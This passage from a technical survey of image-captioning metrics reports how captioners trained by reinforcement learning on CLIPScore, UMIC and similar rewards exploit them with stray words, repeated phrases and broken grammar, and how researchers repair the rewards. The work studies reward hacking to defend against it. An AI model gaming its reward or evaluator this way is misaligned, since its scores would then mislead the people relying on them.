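| LLaVA-OneVision as judge | 60.6% | 53.7% | 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-VL as judge | 62.5% | 55.2% | 0.908 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 62.8% | 55.7% | 0.930 |
| GPT-4o with a reference | 62.7% | 56.0% | 0.943 |
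| Another person | 68.3% | 62.0% | – |

CLIPScore ranks the models in nearly reverse order. Its 77-token limit is only part of the reason, since a version built on Long-CLIP still has a correlation of −0.226. Polos and FLEUR, which lead the table for short captions, do worse than a rule that picks the longer text.

That rule also comes close to the judges on single pairs, where GPT-4o beats it by only four points. The judges' main advantage is in ranking models, as SPICE's was in 2015, because their errors favour particular models less. Cheng and colleagues measured how far each evaluator's win rates for the models differed from the human ones. The average gap was 8.2 percent for METEOR and 4.4 percent for GPT-4o.

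A judge model may favour its own writing, and GPT-4o is judging its own captions alongside those of other models. Human raters also place GPT-4o at or near the top, so favouring itwould barely change its rank, and the ranking can't show whether this bias exists. The open judges offer some reassurance, because they did not write GPT-4o's captions and still reach almost the same ranking.

For routine use, Cheng and colleagues built CapArena-Auto, in which GPT-4o compares a new model's captions for 600 images with those of three fixed models. A test costs $4, and its ranking correlates with the human one at 0.943. This seems good enough for ranking vision-language models, but when two captions are of similar quality, even the best judge agrees with a person only 56 percent of the time. Newer judges may do better, since all of those in the table date from early 2025 or before.

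### Small errors, negation and word order

Ratings of ordinary captions can't show how a metric scores a caption that is nearly right. Ahmadi and Agrawal tested this for CLIPScore, UMIC and PAC-S in *An Examination of the Robustness of Reference-Free Image Captioning Evaluation Metrics* (2023). They took questions about images, with right and wrong answers, and had a language model turn them into sentences such as "The color of the grass is brown." The right and wrong versions share most of their words. In other tests they negated the correct sentence or shuffled its words. The table shows how often each metric failed to score the correct version higher, which would happen half the time by guessing.

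| Change to the correct sentence | Pairs | CLIPScore | UMIC | PAC-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 38,383 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Negation | 80,530 | 41% | 44% | 42% |
| Shuffled words | 214,354 | 34% | 9% | 43% or 57% |

(Ahmadi and Agrawal's sentence about PAC-S and shuffling allows two readings. PAC-S does worse than CLIPScore on either.)

People failed on 15 percent of the pairs with a wrong answer, while the metrics failed on 46 percent. About a tenth of the answers counted as wrong were actually right, but this explains only a little of the metrics' failure rate.

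CLIPScore does far better on FOIL, probably because the errors are of a different kind. Each incorrect caption in FOIL has one wrong object, and CLIPScore picks the correct version 87 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for FLEUR. In Ahmadi and Agrawal's data, CLIPScore's average is much higher for right answers than for wrong ones when the question asks for an animal (0.54 against 0.44) or a sport (0.58 against 0.48). For colours the two averages are nearly equal, and for counts and clock times the wrong answers score higher. CLIP's vectors seem to record which things are in the picture much better than their number or colour.

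An absurd sentence can score higher than a true one because it names something visible in the image. For one image, CLIPScore gave "The color of the grass is giraffe" 0.74 and the same sentence with the correct word, "brown", 0.41. Ahmadi and Agrawal had rescaled the scores in each experiment to run from 0 to 1. Over 23,841 sets of captions, both CLIPScore and PAC-S gave such absurd sentences a higher average score than the true ones, but UMIC did not.

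CLIP's training loss explains why word order counts for so little. Let $p_{ij}$ be text j's share of the first fraction's denominator for image i. The slope of that half of the loss with respect to the cosine between image i and text j is

$$\frac{p_{ij}-\mathbf{1}[i=j]}{\kappa N}$$

so training stops moving the vectors once the right text has nearly all of the share. Suppose the plane photograph is in a batch with captions about a giraffe, a kitchen and a tennis court. The word "plane" is enough to pick out the right caption. If its cosine is 0.30, the others' are 0.10 and κ is 0.01, each wrong caption has a share of about two in a billion, and there is nothing left to learn.

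If the batch also contained "A mountain flying over a plane", a text network that ignored word order would give it the same vector as "A plane flying over a mountain". Each text would have half the share, the image's loss would jump from almost zero to log 2, or 0.69, and training would push the two texts' vectors apart. But web batches almost never contain two texts with the same words in a different order, so the loss rarely penalizes CLIP for ignoring word order. CLIP can still learn to encode it, and CLIPScore ranks the original caption above the scrambled one about two thirds of the time.

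The same reasoning applies to negation and counting, since a batch seldom contains both "two giraffes" and "three giraffes" for one picture. PAC-S adds matching pairs but still contrasts them only with captions of other images, so its training does not solve this problem. UMIC's training includes a shuffled copy of every good caption, and it fails on 9 percent of shuffled sentences. Its training included no negated captions, and it does no better than the others on negation.

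Repetition has been studied less. Ahmadi and Agrawal did not test it, and although UMIC was trained on captions with repeated words, its paper gives no separate result for them. In one example from Matsuda and colleagues, a caption says more than once that a stadium is used for football matches. Human raters and VELA both gave it 0.5 for fluency, while GPT-4o gave it 1.0. This is only one caption, but it suggests that a judge model can fail to penalize repetition that readers would notice.

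Ahmadi and Agrawal also varied which objects a caption mentions, using sentences of the form "There is a person and a sports ball." CLIPScore's average rose from 0.449 with one object to 0.512 with two and 0.561 with three. It was also higher when the sentence named a large object (0.434) instead of a small one (0.396). Both preferences can be reasonable, since a caption that covers more of the picture is often better. But the three-object sentence still averaged 0.540 with its words shuffled, more than the intact sentence with two objects. UMIC gave every shuffled version a lower average than any intact one.

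CLIPScore can rise when a caption mentions another object but becomes less grammatical, and captioners trained on CLIPScore can learn to write such captions. *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training* (2024) reports that one of these captioners got a CIDEr of 2.1 on nocaps, a set of photographs with objects that COCO lacks, while a captioner trained on an improved PAC-S got 49.1.

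## What captioners learn from an image-text similarity reward

CIDEr rewards a caption for resembling what people wrote about the image. People mostly name the most obvious objects in a photograph, so a captioner trained on their captions learns to write sentences that fit many photographs equally well. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (Cho, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the reference captions. In one of the paper's examples, cyclists ride down a city street past a blue sign. None of the five reference captions mentions the sign, so CIDEr gives a captioner no credit for correctly mentioning it.

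Cho and colleagues used CLIPScore as the reward, which scores a caption against the image and needs no reference captions. The idea of rewarding distinctive captions was older. *Show, Tell and Discriminate* (2018) rewarded a caption for matching its own image better than the other images in a batch, but it also kept CIDEr, which relies on references, in the reward.

### CLIPScore as the only reward

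They trained a captioner on COCO by maximum likelihood for 15 passes over the data, then trained copies of it for another 25 passes, each on a different reward. They used self-critical training, but compared the greedy caption with one from beam search instead of one sampled at random. To measure how distinctive the captions were, they had CLIP rank the test images by similarity to each caption and counted how often the captioned image came first.

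| Captions | CIDEr | METEOR | CLIPScore | Right image first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (first of the five references) | – | – | – | 29.5% |
| Likelihood training | 110.3 | 27.2 | 0.758 | 21.8% |
| Trained on CIDEr | 124.9 | 28.7 | 0.759 | 20.9% |
| Trained on CLIPScore | 11.2 | 18.7 | 0.860 | 42.5% |
| Trained on CIDEr and CLIPScore | 124.6 | 28.8 | 0.772 | 24.4% |
| Trained on CLIPScore and grammar | 71.0 | 24.9 | 0.793 | 35.8% |

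Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by more than 14 points, left CLIPScore where it was and made the captions slightly less distinctive, which supports the complaint about references. Training on CLIPScore doubled the retrieval score, to well above that of human captions, but CIDEr fell sharply to 11.2.

A low CIDEr score alone is weak evidence that a caption is bad, because a caption full of details that the references lack will score badly even if those details are correct. The captions themselves are stronger evidence. For the image of cyclists, the CIDEr-trained captioner wrote "a group of people riding bikes down a city street". The CLIPScore-trained one began with "several cyclists moving and bicycles near a restaurant and a blue advertisement" and ended with "a red brick building motion stance p". The second caption includes the restaurant, the sign and the brick wall, but it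 also adds words that make no sense.

The captioner adds the same stray words to captions of very different photographs. Cho and colleagues print its output for seven photographs, of boats, a zebra, a dog, elephants, cyclists, a train and an airport. All seven captions contain "motion", "stance" or "position", usually at the end. Words that fit such different scenes equally well can't be describing any one of them. A likely explanation is that they move a caption's vector slightly closer to those of photographs in general, and that the captioner learned to add them by trial and error. CLIPScore has no term for length or grammar, so it doesn't penalize the extra words.

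CLIPScore rose only slightly, from 0.758 to 0.860. The score is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between caption and image, so the cosine rose by about 0.04.

### Adding a grammar score

CLIP learned to match texts with images and never had to judge whether a sentence was well formed. Cho and colleagues therefore gave it that task. They attached a grammar head, a small two-layer network that takes CLIP's vector for a caption and outputs a probability g(c) that the caption is grammatical. Its positive examples are COCO's reference captions, and its negative examples are the same captions after one of five kinds of damage:

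- **Repeat.** A run of one to three words gets one to three extra copies at random places.
- **Remove.** A run of one to three words disappears.
- **Insert.** One to three random words from the vocabulary go in.
- **Swap.** Random words from the vocabulary replace one to three words.
- **Shuffle.** All the words change places at random.

The head minimises the same cross-entropy loss as Cui and colleagues' critic. CLIP's text network trains along with it, on the sum of this loss and CLIP's original contrastive loss, while the image network stays fixed. The contrastive loss is there to keep the text network matching captions to images while it learns about grammar. The captioner's reward is then

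$$R(I,c)=2\,\mathrm{CLIPScore}(I,c)+g(c)$$

With these weights, ungrammatical captions lose more reward than they gain. A full training run on CLIPScore alone raised CLIPScore by about 0.10, which would add 0.20 to this reward. If stray words lower g from 0.9 to 0.1, the reward falls by 0.80. Once g is near 1, however, only CLIPScore is left to improve, so the grammar head acts more as a constraint than as a second objective.

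With the combined reward, CIDEr recovered to 71.0 and the captioner kept over two thirds of its gain in retrieval. It described the cyclists as people "riding their bikes on the busy street with a blue sign". Its English was still odd in places, as when it described a single zebra as "standing together in the snowy ground next to a stone" and a man on a bicycle as "walking on a bike". Both phrases are grammatical enough to get past a detector trained on scrambled text.

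Mixing CLIPScore with CIDEr instead also prevented the stray words but lost most of the benefit. The resulting model was hardly distinguishable from one trained on CIDEr alone. CIDEr had similarly dominated the sum in SPIDEr.

### Details and preferences

COCO's references can't show whether the extra details are good, so Cho and colleagues collected a new test set, FineCapEval. It has 1,000 images, half from COCO and half from Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images and their accompanying text. Five people wrote a detailed caption for each image and marked which phrases described the background, the objects and the relations between objects. The table gives CIDEr against the detailed captions and, for each kind of phrase, the average share of its words that appear in the candidate caption.

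| Trained on | CIDEr | Background | Objects | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 13.5 | 11.6 | 13.0 | 19.8 |
| CIDEr | 12.8 | 13.1 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| CLIPScore | 13.9 | 20.8 | 26.4 | 24.9 |
| CLIPScore and grammar | 19.3 | 21.8 | 25.5 | 27.5 |

The CIDEr-trained captioner comes closest on objects and is furthest behind on background. This fits the original argument, since COCO's caption writers named the objects and often left out the background.

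The last three columns measure only recall, so they need the same caution as SPICE. A caption loses nothing for wrong or meaningless words, and the captioner that wrote "motion stance" scores highest on objects. The published code also counts a word as present if the same string of letters occurs anywhere in the caption, so "car" matches "carpet". CIDEr scores are harder to inflate, and the captioner with the grammar reward has a clear lead on them.

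The best evidence is a human evaluation on 50 of the Conceptual Captions images, in which ten Mechanical Turk workers per question compared captions from the grammar version with captions from the CIDEr-trained or the likelihood-trained captioner.

| Question | Against CIDEr training: win / lose | Against likelihood training: win / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 51.0 / 30.8 | 49.0 / 41.8 |
| Background | 53.9 / 25.4 | 52.8 / 35.0 |
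| Objects | 55.2 / 32.8 | 52.0 / 36.6 |
| Attributes | 55.8 / 37.2 | 57.2 / 36.8 |
| Relations | 49.2 / 39.6 | 44.6 / 44.2 |

(The remaining answers were ties.)

The overall preference over CIDEr training is strong, but the preference over likelihood training is weaker than Cho and colleagues' phrase "strongly prefer" implies. With about 500 answers, a split of 49.0 to 41.8 has a p-value of about 0.09 even if all the answers are treated as independent, which they aren't, because each pair of captions received ten answers. Judging from the two columns together, people may also have liked the CIDEr-trained captions less than the likelihood-trained ones on these images. Dognin and colleagues had found a small difference in the opposite direction on COCO. The images here came from the web, where patterns learned from COCO's references may do more harm.

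The 42.5 percent figure is for the captioner trained on CLIPScore alone, whose captions the workers never saw. Their preferences therefore support a similarity reward combined with a grammar score.

### Retrieval by CLIP and retrieval by people

That figure is also flawed because the retrieval test ranked images by their cosine similarity to the caption, and the captioner had learned to raise a caption's cosine similarity to its image. The test used CLIP ViT-B/32, CLIPScore's default model.

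The two quantities are not identical, though, because the ranking of the images would not have changed if the stray words had only raised the caption's similarity to every image by the same amount. So the captions must contain more information about their particular images, at least in a form that CLIP can use. People may or may not be able to use that information.

Dessì, Gualdoni and colleagues (2022), in *Communication breakdown*, give reason to doubt it. They used sets of ten nearly identical frames from one video scene, with a caption for one frame in each set, and asked either CLIP or people to find that frame. Guessing would succeed 10 percent of the time. ClipCap, which had not been trained on any CLIP reward, wrote the machine captions. People who had seen all ten frames wrote the human captions, trying to single out one frame. CLIP still found the right frame more often with the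 machine captions (27.9 percent of the time) than with the human captions (17.4 percent).

They then gave people 1,044 of these sets, half of which CLIP had solved from the machine caption.

| Who looked for the frame | With human captions | With machine captions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 54.3% | 12.8% |
| CLIP | 16.3% | 50.0% |

People could do little better than guess from captions that had led CLIP to the right frame half the time. The selection of captions explains CLIP's 50.0 but not people's 12.8. The test was extreme, because it used a single captioner that itself uses CLIP to encode images, and because neighbouring video frames differ far less than ordinary photographs do. Even so, when CLIP-based results are better for machine captions than for human ones, as in Cho and colleagues' comparison of 42.5 with 29.5, that is weak evidence that the machine captions are better.

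A direct test is to train a captioner on CLIP's retrieval and then have people do the retrieving. Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, did this with ClipCap. Their reward differs from CLIPScore in one important way. If m(c, i) is CLIP's match between caption c and image i, and D is a set of 99 other images, the reward is

$$R(c,i,D)=\log\frac{e^{m(c,i)}}{\sum_{i'\in D\cup\{i\}}e^{m(c,i')}}$$

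Suppose some stray words add δ to the caption's similarity with every image. The numerator and every term of the sum then grow by the same factor $e^{\delta}$, which cancels, so the reward doesn't change. The same words would raise the reward under CLIPScore. To do well on this reward, a captioner has to write a caption that fits its own image better than it fits the other images.

On COCO, this training raised CLIP's retrieval accuracy among 100 images from 74.2 to 84.8 percent, while CIDEr fell only from 108.6 to 105.4. The reward formula may partly explain this result, and Dessì and colleagues report that it worked better than a plain similarity reward in their setup. But they also used a very low learning rate of 10⁻⁷, and a captioner whose weights change less is less likely to learn to exploit the reward.

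In a human test on Conceptual Captions, with 500 sets of ten similar images, people found the right image 36.2 percent of the time from the original ClipCap's captions and 47.6 percent from the retrained model's. The improvement is far beyond chance, so a good part of what a captioner learns from CLIP's retrieval helps people. CIDEr on the same collection had fallen from 87.2 to 55.3, so a researcher who looked only at CIDEr would have rejected the better captioner.

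The retrained captions also beat the original human ones, at 42.8 percent. That lead is less impressive because with 500 sets it could be chance, and the human texts were written for web pages (one reads "digital art selected for the #"). A caption can also lead to the right image without describing it correctly. One retrained caption wrongly called a cartoon figure a bird, but its mention of the figure's pink nose was enough to find the image.

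Retrieval is still used to check captions. *Re$^3$Cap* (2026) searches once with the image and once with its caption, and treats any difference between the results as a sign that the caption has invented something. The video-frame experiment suggests that matching results do not necessarily mean people would find the caption accurate.

### Five metrics as rewards for one captioner

For Cho and colleagues, the stray words were an obstacle to better captions. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) deliberately looked for such flaws in *Cobra Effect in Reference-Free Image Captioning Metrics*. They reasoned that if a metric has a flaw, a captioner trained on it will produce captions that reveal the flaw. The title refers to a story about colonial Delhi, where officials paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect it.

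One Transformer captioner was trained on COCO's reference captions for 15 passes. Copies of it were then given 20 passes of self-critical training, each with a different reference-free metric as the reward. The five metrics were CLIPScore, UMIC, BLIPScore, InfoMetIC and InfoMetIC-plus. BLIPScore applies CLIPScore's formula to BLIP, another model trained on images and texts. InfoMetIC also checks for wrong words and for parts of the image that the caption leaves out, and InfoMetIC-plus is a variant of it.

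Before this second stage, the captioner scored 110.5 on CIDEr and 27.4 on METEOR, and it described one photograph as "a green bus driving down a street next to a forest".

| Reward | Its own score, before and after | CIDEr after | METEOR after | How the caption for the bus ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIPScore | 45.1 → 47.0 | 68.4 | 26.9 | "a tree tree next the street next" |
| CLIPScore | 73.5 → 77.2 | 52.6 | 27.3 | "next to a green tree with" |
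| InfoMetIC | 40.3 → 46.3 | 47.5 | 26.9 | "on the side of a road next to a tree" |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 10.9 → 15.2 | 38.2 | 26.9 | "next to a tree on a" |
| UMIC | 66.5 → 74.0 | 35.0 | 24.8 | "trees and some green trees and some" |

Every captioner got worse even though every metric's score rose. Ma and colleagues read the test captions and found faults in nearly all of them, mostly repeated words and phrases. The InfoMetIC caption in the table ends like a sentence only because it mentions the tree twice. For an image of a dog on a rug, the CLIPScore-trained captioner wrote "on a rug with a white ball" twice. Several of the printed captions are exactly twenty words long, so the captioners probably kept writing until they hit a length limit, as the SPICE-trained captioner did at thirty words.

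The damage barely changed METEOR scores. Four of the five captioners stayed within half a point of their starting scores, probably because METEOR favours recall and the captions still contained the right nouns. CIDEr was much more sensitive to the damage, despite its faults as a measure of quality.

Captioners mostly lost more CIDEr when the score they were trained on rose more. Those trained on BLIPScore and CLIPScore raised these scores by 4 and 5 percent and lost the least CIDEr, while InfoMetIC rose by 15 percent and InfoMetIC-plus by 39 percent. This is partly because Ma and colleagues divided each difference in reward by the greedy caption's score, so a one-point gain counted about seven times as much in training under InfoMetIC-plus as under CLIPScore. The table is therefore a poor guide to which metric is easiest to exploit. Cho and colleagues' captioner fits the same pattern, with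 a much larger rise in CLIPScore and a much lower CIDEr.

UMIC is the exception among the five. Its score rose by 11 percent and it did the most harm, although its designers had trained it on captions with shuffled, missing and repeated words. That training helped UMIC reject shuffled sentences in Ahmadi and Agrawal's tests. But the training captions repeated words at random, while the captioner learned to repeat whole phrases, such as "with a white ball", with their words in the right order. UMIC apparently did not penalize this kind of repetition.

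### Retraining the metric on the captions that exploited it

Ma and colleagues drew the natural conclusion. Instead of guessing which faults a captioner will produce, a designer can let the captioner produce them and use the results as training data. They called this Self-Improving and applied it to CLIPScore. For each of COCO's 113,287 training images, they took one human caption $t_i$ as the good example and the caption $u_i$ from the CLIPScore-trained captioner as the bad one. Then they retrained CLIP with its usual contrastive loss, changing only the half in which an image has to pick its text. For image $v_i$, the share of the right text became

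$$\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_i)/\kappa}}{\sum_j\big(e^{\cos(v_i,t_j)/\kappa}+e^{\cos(v_i,u_j)/\kappa}\big)}$$

The term with $u_j$ is new. It trains the model to match each image to its human caption in a batch that also contains the bad captions, including the one written for that image.

This adds wrong texts with the right nouns, which CLIP's original training lacked. The human caption and the bad caption name the same dog and ball. Suppose their cosines with the image are 0.30 and 0.32, and κ is 0.01. Ignoring the rest of the batch, the human caption's share is only 12 percent and the loss is 2.13. If training pushes the bad caption down to 0.25, the human caption's share rises to 99.3 percent and the loss falls to almost zero. The shared nouns can't separate the two captions, so CLIP has to use the repetition.

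Ma and colleagues left CLIP's two large networks frozen and retrained only the final layers that project their outputs into the shared space. Since that was enough, the text network's output must already have contained information about the repetition, and the original projection made little use of it.

For comparison, they also fine-tuned CLIP on the human captions alone. They tested both versions on Flickr8K-Expert and on their own new test, Flaws Caption, which has 5,000 images with ten captions each, five written by people and five with flaws. A metric succeeds on an image if its top-scoring caption is a human one, so random guessing would succeed on 50% of images.

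| Metric | Flaws Caption | Kendall's tau, Flickr8K-Expert |
|---|---|---|
| UMIC | 31.3 | – |
| InfoMetIC | 31.8 | – |
| InfoMetIC-plus | 40.8 | – |
| BLIPScore | 58.4 | – |
| CLIPScore | 55.2 | 53.5 |
| CLIPScore, fine-tuned on human captions | 56.3 | 57.4 |
| CLIPScore, Self-Improving | 96.6 | 56.3 |

On Flaws Caption, CLIPScore is barely more accurate than guessing, and UMIC and InfoMetIC rank a flawed caption first about two thirds of the time. Fine-tuning CLIP on good captions does very little to reduce these errors, but including flawed captions in the training nearly eliminates them.

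On Flickr8K-Expert, the repaired metric scores slightly lower than the fine-tuned one. Ma and colleagues explain that this set contains none of the flaws they had found, which accounts for the lack of improvement but not for the drop. The one-point drop may be a small side effect of the repair or just noise. A researcher who chose the metric that agreed better with human ratings here would have picked the fine-tuned one. But when Ma and colleagues trained a captioner on that metric, it wrote "wooden" eleven times in a row in describing a photograph of a cutting board. The captioner trained on the repaired metric described the same photograph as "a wooden cutting board with some wooden utensils".

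### How much the repair proves

The flawed captions in the test probably resemble those in the training data, which would make the score of 96.6 less meaningful. Ma and colleagues do not specify where the test's flawed captions came from, but there are five for each image, and the experiment had produced five captioners that write flawed captions. If each captioner supplied one, a fifth of the flawed captions came from the captioner whose output was used to train the repair, and the rest came from closely related captioners. The low scores of UMIC and InfoMetIC are consistent with this guess, since the test would then include captions optimized to score well on them. The scores of CLIPScore and BLIPScore, which stay just above 50, fit it less well.

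The metric could also have scored 96.6 by learning to recognise machine writing, as Cui and colleagues' critic did when it trained without corrupted captions. In the repair's training data, all the good captions were written by people and all the bad ones by machines, and the good captions in Flaws Caption are all human too. Flickr8K-Expert can't rule out this explanation because it contains no machine captions. A test that included good machine captions and careless human ones would have helped.

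Better evidence comes from the captioner that Ma and colleagues trained on the repaired metric, because that training could have produced captions that exploited new flaws in the metric. They had GPT-4V, a vision-language model from OpenAI, grade captions from eight captioners for 5,000 test images, on a scale from 0 to 1, for qualities such as coherence, relevance and fluency. These are the differences from the likelihood-trained captioner's grades, multiplied by 100.

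| Reward | Difference in average grade |
|---|---|
| The five original metrics | −13.7 to −23.0 |
| CLIPScore, fine-tuned on human captions | −3.2 |
| CLIPScore, Self-Improving | +5.7 |

Reinforcement learning with any of the five original metrics made the captioner much worse, and only the repaired metric improved it. In the printed examples, the captioner trained with the repaired metric writes short, readable captions, and one correctly describes a blue cloth that the likelihood-trained captioner mistook for a cake. One more round of optimisation therefore did not bring back the old faults or produce new ones bad enough for GPT-4V to mark down heavily. No people graded the captions, and a judge model may overlook subtler faults, such as an invented detail in a fluent sentence.

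In the journal version of the study, *Hacking reference-free image captioning metrics*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the repair Negative Text Contrastive Learning. They again find it more robust, still using GPT-4V as the judge.

A longer or different search might well find new exploits. Ma and colleagues note that they used only one type of captioner, with a vocabulary of fewer than 10,000 words. Both limits matter because what a captioner exploits depends on the captioner as well as the metric. Cho and colleagues had also trained a captioner on CLIPScore, and it learned to use "motion" and "stance", which appear in none of the captions that Ma and colleagues print. A metric repaired with examples of repeated phrases has not been trained to penalize those words.

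One response is to collect exploits from more than one source. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (2024) retrains CLIP with bad captions from two captioners, one trained on CLIPScore and the other on PAC-S. Another response is to retrain the reward model each time the captioner learns a new exploit. Repeated often enough, this becomes adversarial training again, but with a pretrained critic.

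## Keeping the captioner close to human language

Retraining a metric removes only the faults that are already known, so researchers have also tried to keep the captioner close to human language. Some add a term to the reward that drops when captions stop resembling human ones. Others keep the reward as it is and limit how much training can change the captioner. With either method, the captioner scores lower on the original reward than it otherwise could.

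### Adding an n-gram metric

The simplest safeguard is to put CIDEr back into the reward. *L-CLIPScore* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) mixes it with the score of a compressed CLIP that has a third of the original's parameters and runs almost twice as fast. The paper gives a captioner 15 passes of likelihood training on COCO, then 25 passes of self-critical training with different mixtures of the two scores.

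| Share of L-CLIPScore in the reward | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | SPICE | L-CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CIDEr only) | 33.9 | 114.5 | 19.9 | 76.3 |
| 30% | 34.2 | 116.2 | 20.6 | 77.3 |
| 50% | 34.4 | 115.3 | 20.4 | 77.4 |
| 70% | 34.6 | 116.7 | 20.7 | 78.0 |
| 100% | 18.3 | 47.2 | 18.2 | 82.3 |

(The paper's formula attaches these weights to CIDEr, but its text and results fit the table above.)

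With L-CLIPScore as the only reward, the captioner wrote "a green fire hydrant on a sidewalk in a park area" and then repeated "area" five more times. Li and colleagues explain that words for visible things raise the caption's similarity to the image, but the score does not require articles, prepositions or sentence structure. CIDEr adds that requirement, because a run of repeated words matches no reference and makes the caption too long.

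A small amount of CIDEr should be enough, as the scores in the table show. Going from the first row to the last raises L-CLIPScore by 0.060 and lowers CIDEr by 0.673 on its original scale. If CIDEr has weight w in the reward, the collapsed captions change it by

$$0.060\,(1-w)-0.673\,w$$

which is negative once w exceeds about 8 percent. All three mixtures are far above that, so it makes sense that they give such similar results.

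The safeguard removes most of the gain in L-CLIPScore, which rises by 6.0 points when it is the whole reward but by at most 1.7 in the mixtures. Cho and colleagues had found the same with CLIPScore. Oddly, the mixtures also score higher on CIDEr than CIDEr training does. The similarity term may help the captioner with new images, but differences of one or two points between single runs could also be noise.

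Other additions to the reward target one known fault. *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025) reports that captioners trained on a preference reward mostly hacked it through length. If a caption has $L_c$ words and the expected length is $L_e$, the remedy subtracts

$$\alpha\left(1-\frac{L_e}{L_c}\right)\max(0,\,L_c-L_e)$$

For an expected length of 10, a caption of 12 words loses 0.33α and one of 20 words loses 5α, so the penalty for small overruns is light. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) similarly discounts the reward of captions that hedge too many of their claims.

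### Bad captions from the captioner itself

*Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* presents Self-Cap, which retrains CLIP on bad captions from two captioners, one trained with CLIPScore and the other with PAC-S, and then uses it as the only reward. The most useful experiment retrained CLIP on different sets of bad captions and trained a new captioner with each resulting CLIP as the reward.

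| Bad captions used to retrain CLIP | CIDEr of the new captioner |
|---|---|
| Human captions damaged by rule | 41.2 |
| From the CLIPScore-trained captioner | 57.3 |
| From the PAC-S-trained captioner | 78.9 |
| From both captioners | 81.4 |
| From both captioners, plus damaged captions | 60.4 |

The researchers chose the types of damage, which included repeated, missing and swapped words, after looking at real failures. Using the damaged captions still worked hardly better than training on ordinary PAC-S, which gave 40.7, and adding them to the real failures made the result worse. UMIC had also failed as a reward despite similar training, so there is now fairly good evidence that random damage is a poor substitute for captions a captioner has learned to write.

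Self-Cap also lowers the captioner's CIDEr, which was 112.4 before this training, and raises the average number of repeated words per caption from 1.5 to 2.6. That is still far fewer than the 11.2 under plain CLIPScore.

### A discriminator that keeps learning

Self-Cap's reward stops changing once CLIP has been through its retraining. Chaffin, Kijak and Claveau (2024), in *Distinctive Image Captioning*, instead used a discriminator, a critic that learns alongside the captioner. It is a small three-layer network that takes CLIP's vector for a caption and estimates the probability that a person wrote it. CLIP itself stays fixed, whereas the grammar head of Cho and colleagues had altered its text network. The reward is

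$$r(c)=0.94\,r_{\mathrm{sim}}(c)+0.06\,P(\text{a person wrote }c)$$

If s(c, i) is the similarity between caption c and image i, the first term is approximately

$$r_{\mathrm{sim}}(c)\approx\Big[s(c,i)-\max_{c'\neq c}s(c',i)\Big]+\Big[s(c,i)-\max_{i'\neq i}s(c,i')\Big]$$

The first bracket compares the caption with the best competing caption for its image, and the competitors include human captions. The second compares the image with the other image that the caption fits best. Differences between CLIP's cosines are often only a few hundredths, so even with a weight of 0.06, the discriminator can easily determine which captions gain probability.

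It also protects well-formed sentences. An accurate but generic caption gets a negative $r_{\mathrm{sim}}$, and lowering its probability discourages a well-formed sentence without giving the captioner a better one to imitate. According to Chaffin and colleagues, this can make a captioner unlearn grammar.

A second safeguard acts on the training itself by treating human captions as if the captioner had sampled them and weighting each by its reward. Likelihood training therefore continues but favours the most distinctive human captions, which brings in rare words the captioner would seldom sample. The last column of the table, Self-BLEU, measures how much generated captions overlap with one another, and lower values mean more variety.

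| Training | Right image first | CIDEr | SPICE | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 17.1% | 109.0 | 20.7 | 70.5 |
| Reward-weighted human captions only | 20.5% | 110.2 | 21.3 | 61.5 |
| CLIPScore and grammar head | 31.8% | 41.2 | 19.7 | 80.7 |
| CLIPScore and discriminator | 34.7% | 46.2 | 18.5 | 68.9 |
| Full reward | 35.2% | 76.1 | 19.2 | 58.0 |
| Full reward and weighted human captions | 33.8% | 86.2 | 20.1 | 57.6 |

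Replacing the grammar head with the discriminator made captions more varied and distinctive. CLIP rewards stock phrases such as "in the background" and the grammar head accepts them, but the discriminator learns that they mark a caption as machine-generated. The effect on quality is less clear, since CIDEr rose while SPICE fell.

Replacing plain CLIPScore with $r_{\mathrm{sim}}$ produced the largest gain in CIDEr. This may be partly because the stronger baselines in $r_{\mathrm{sim}}$ shrink the similarity reward, which gives the discriminator more influence. Chaffin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, which they could have tested by keeping the old baseline and giving the discriminator more weight.

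On their own, reward-weighted human captions improve retrieval by 3.4 points without lowering CIDEr. With the full reward, they recover ten points of CIDEr but lower retrieval by 1.4 points. *MGRL-RSCC* (2026), whose captioner describes changes between two satellite images, uses a simpler form of the same idea, a weighted sum of the ordinary likelihood loss and the self-critical loss.

### A listener that cannot learn

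Dessì and colleagues trained their captioner on a retrieval task in which a frozen CLIP model, acting as the listener, had to pick the right image from among 99 distractors.

Freezing the listener matters because two models that learn together can develop a private code. Three photographs, of a plane, a kitchen and a tennis court, can be paired with three captions in six ways. If the captioner and the listener learned the same pairing, they would earn the full reward whichever pairing it was, even if "A plane flying over a mountain" meant the kitchen. Chaffin and colleagues compare such a code to a hash function, which gives each item a label with no readable meaning. A frozen CLIP already associates "plane" with planes because it learned from text that people wrote, and the captioner has to use that association because it can't change it.

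A captioner can still learn the quirks of a frozen listener. In the earlier video-frame experiment, CLIP found the right frame from captions that were almost useless to people. Dessì and colleagues saw a possible sign of this when they made the task harder by choosing ten of the 99 distractors for their resemblance to the target. On COCO, the training dataset, retrieval rose slightly from 84.8 to 85.2 percent, but CIDEr fell from 105.4 to 98.7. Retrieval on Conceptual Captions fell from 83.6 to 82.0 percent. They suspect that the captioner had overfitted to the listener and propose alternating between several listeners during training.

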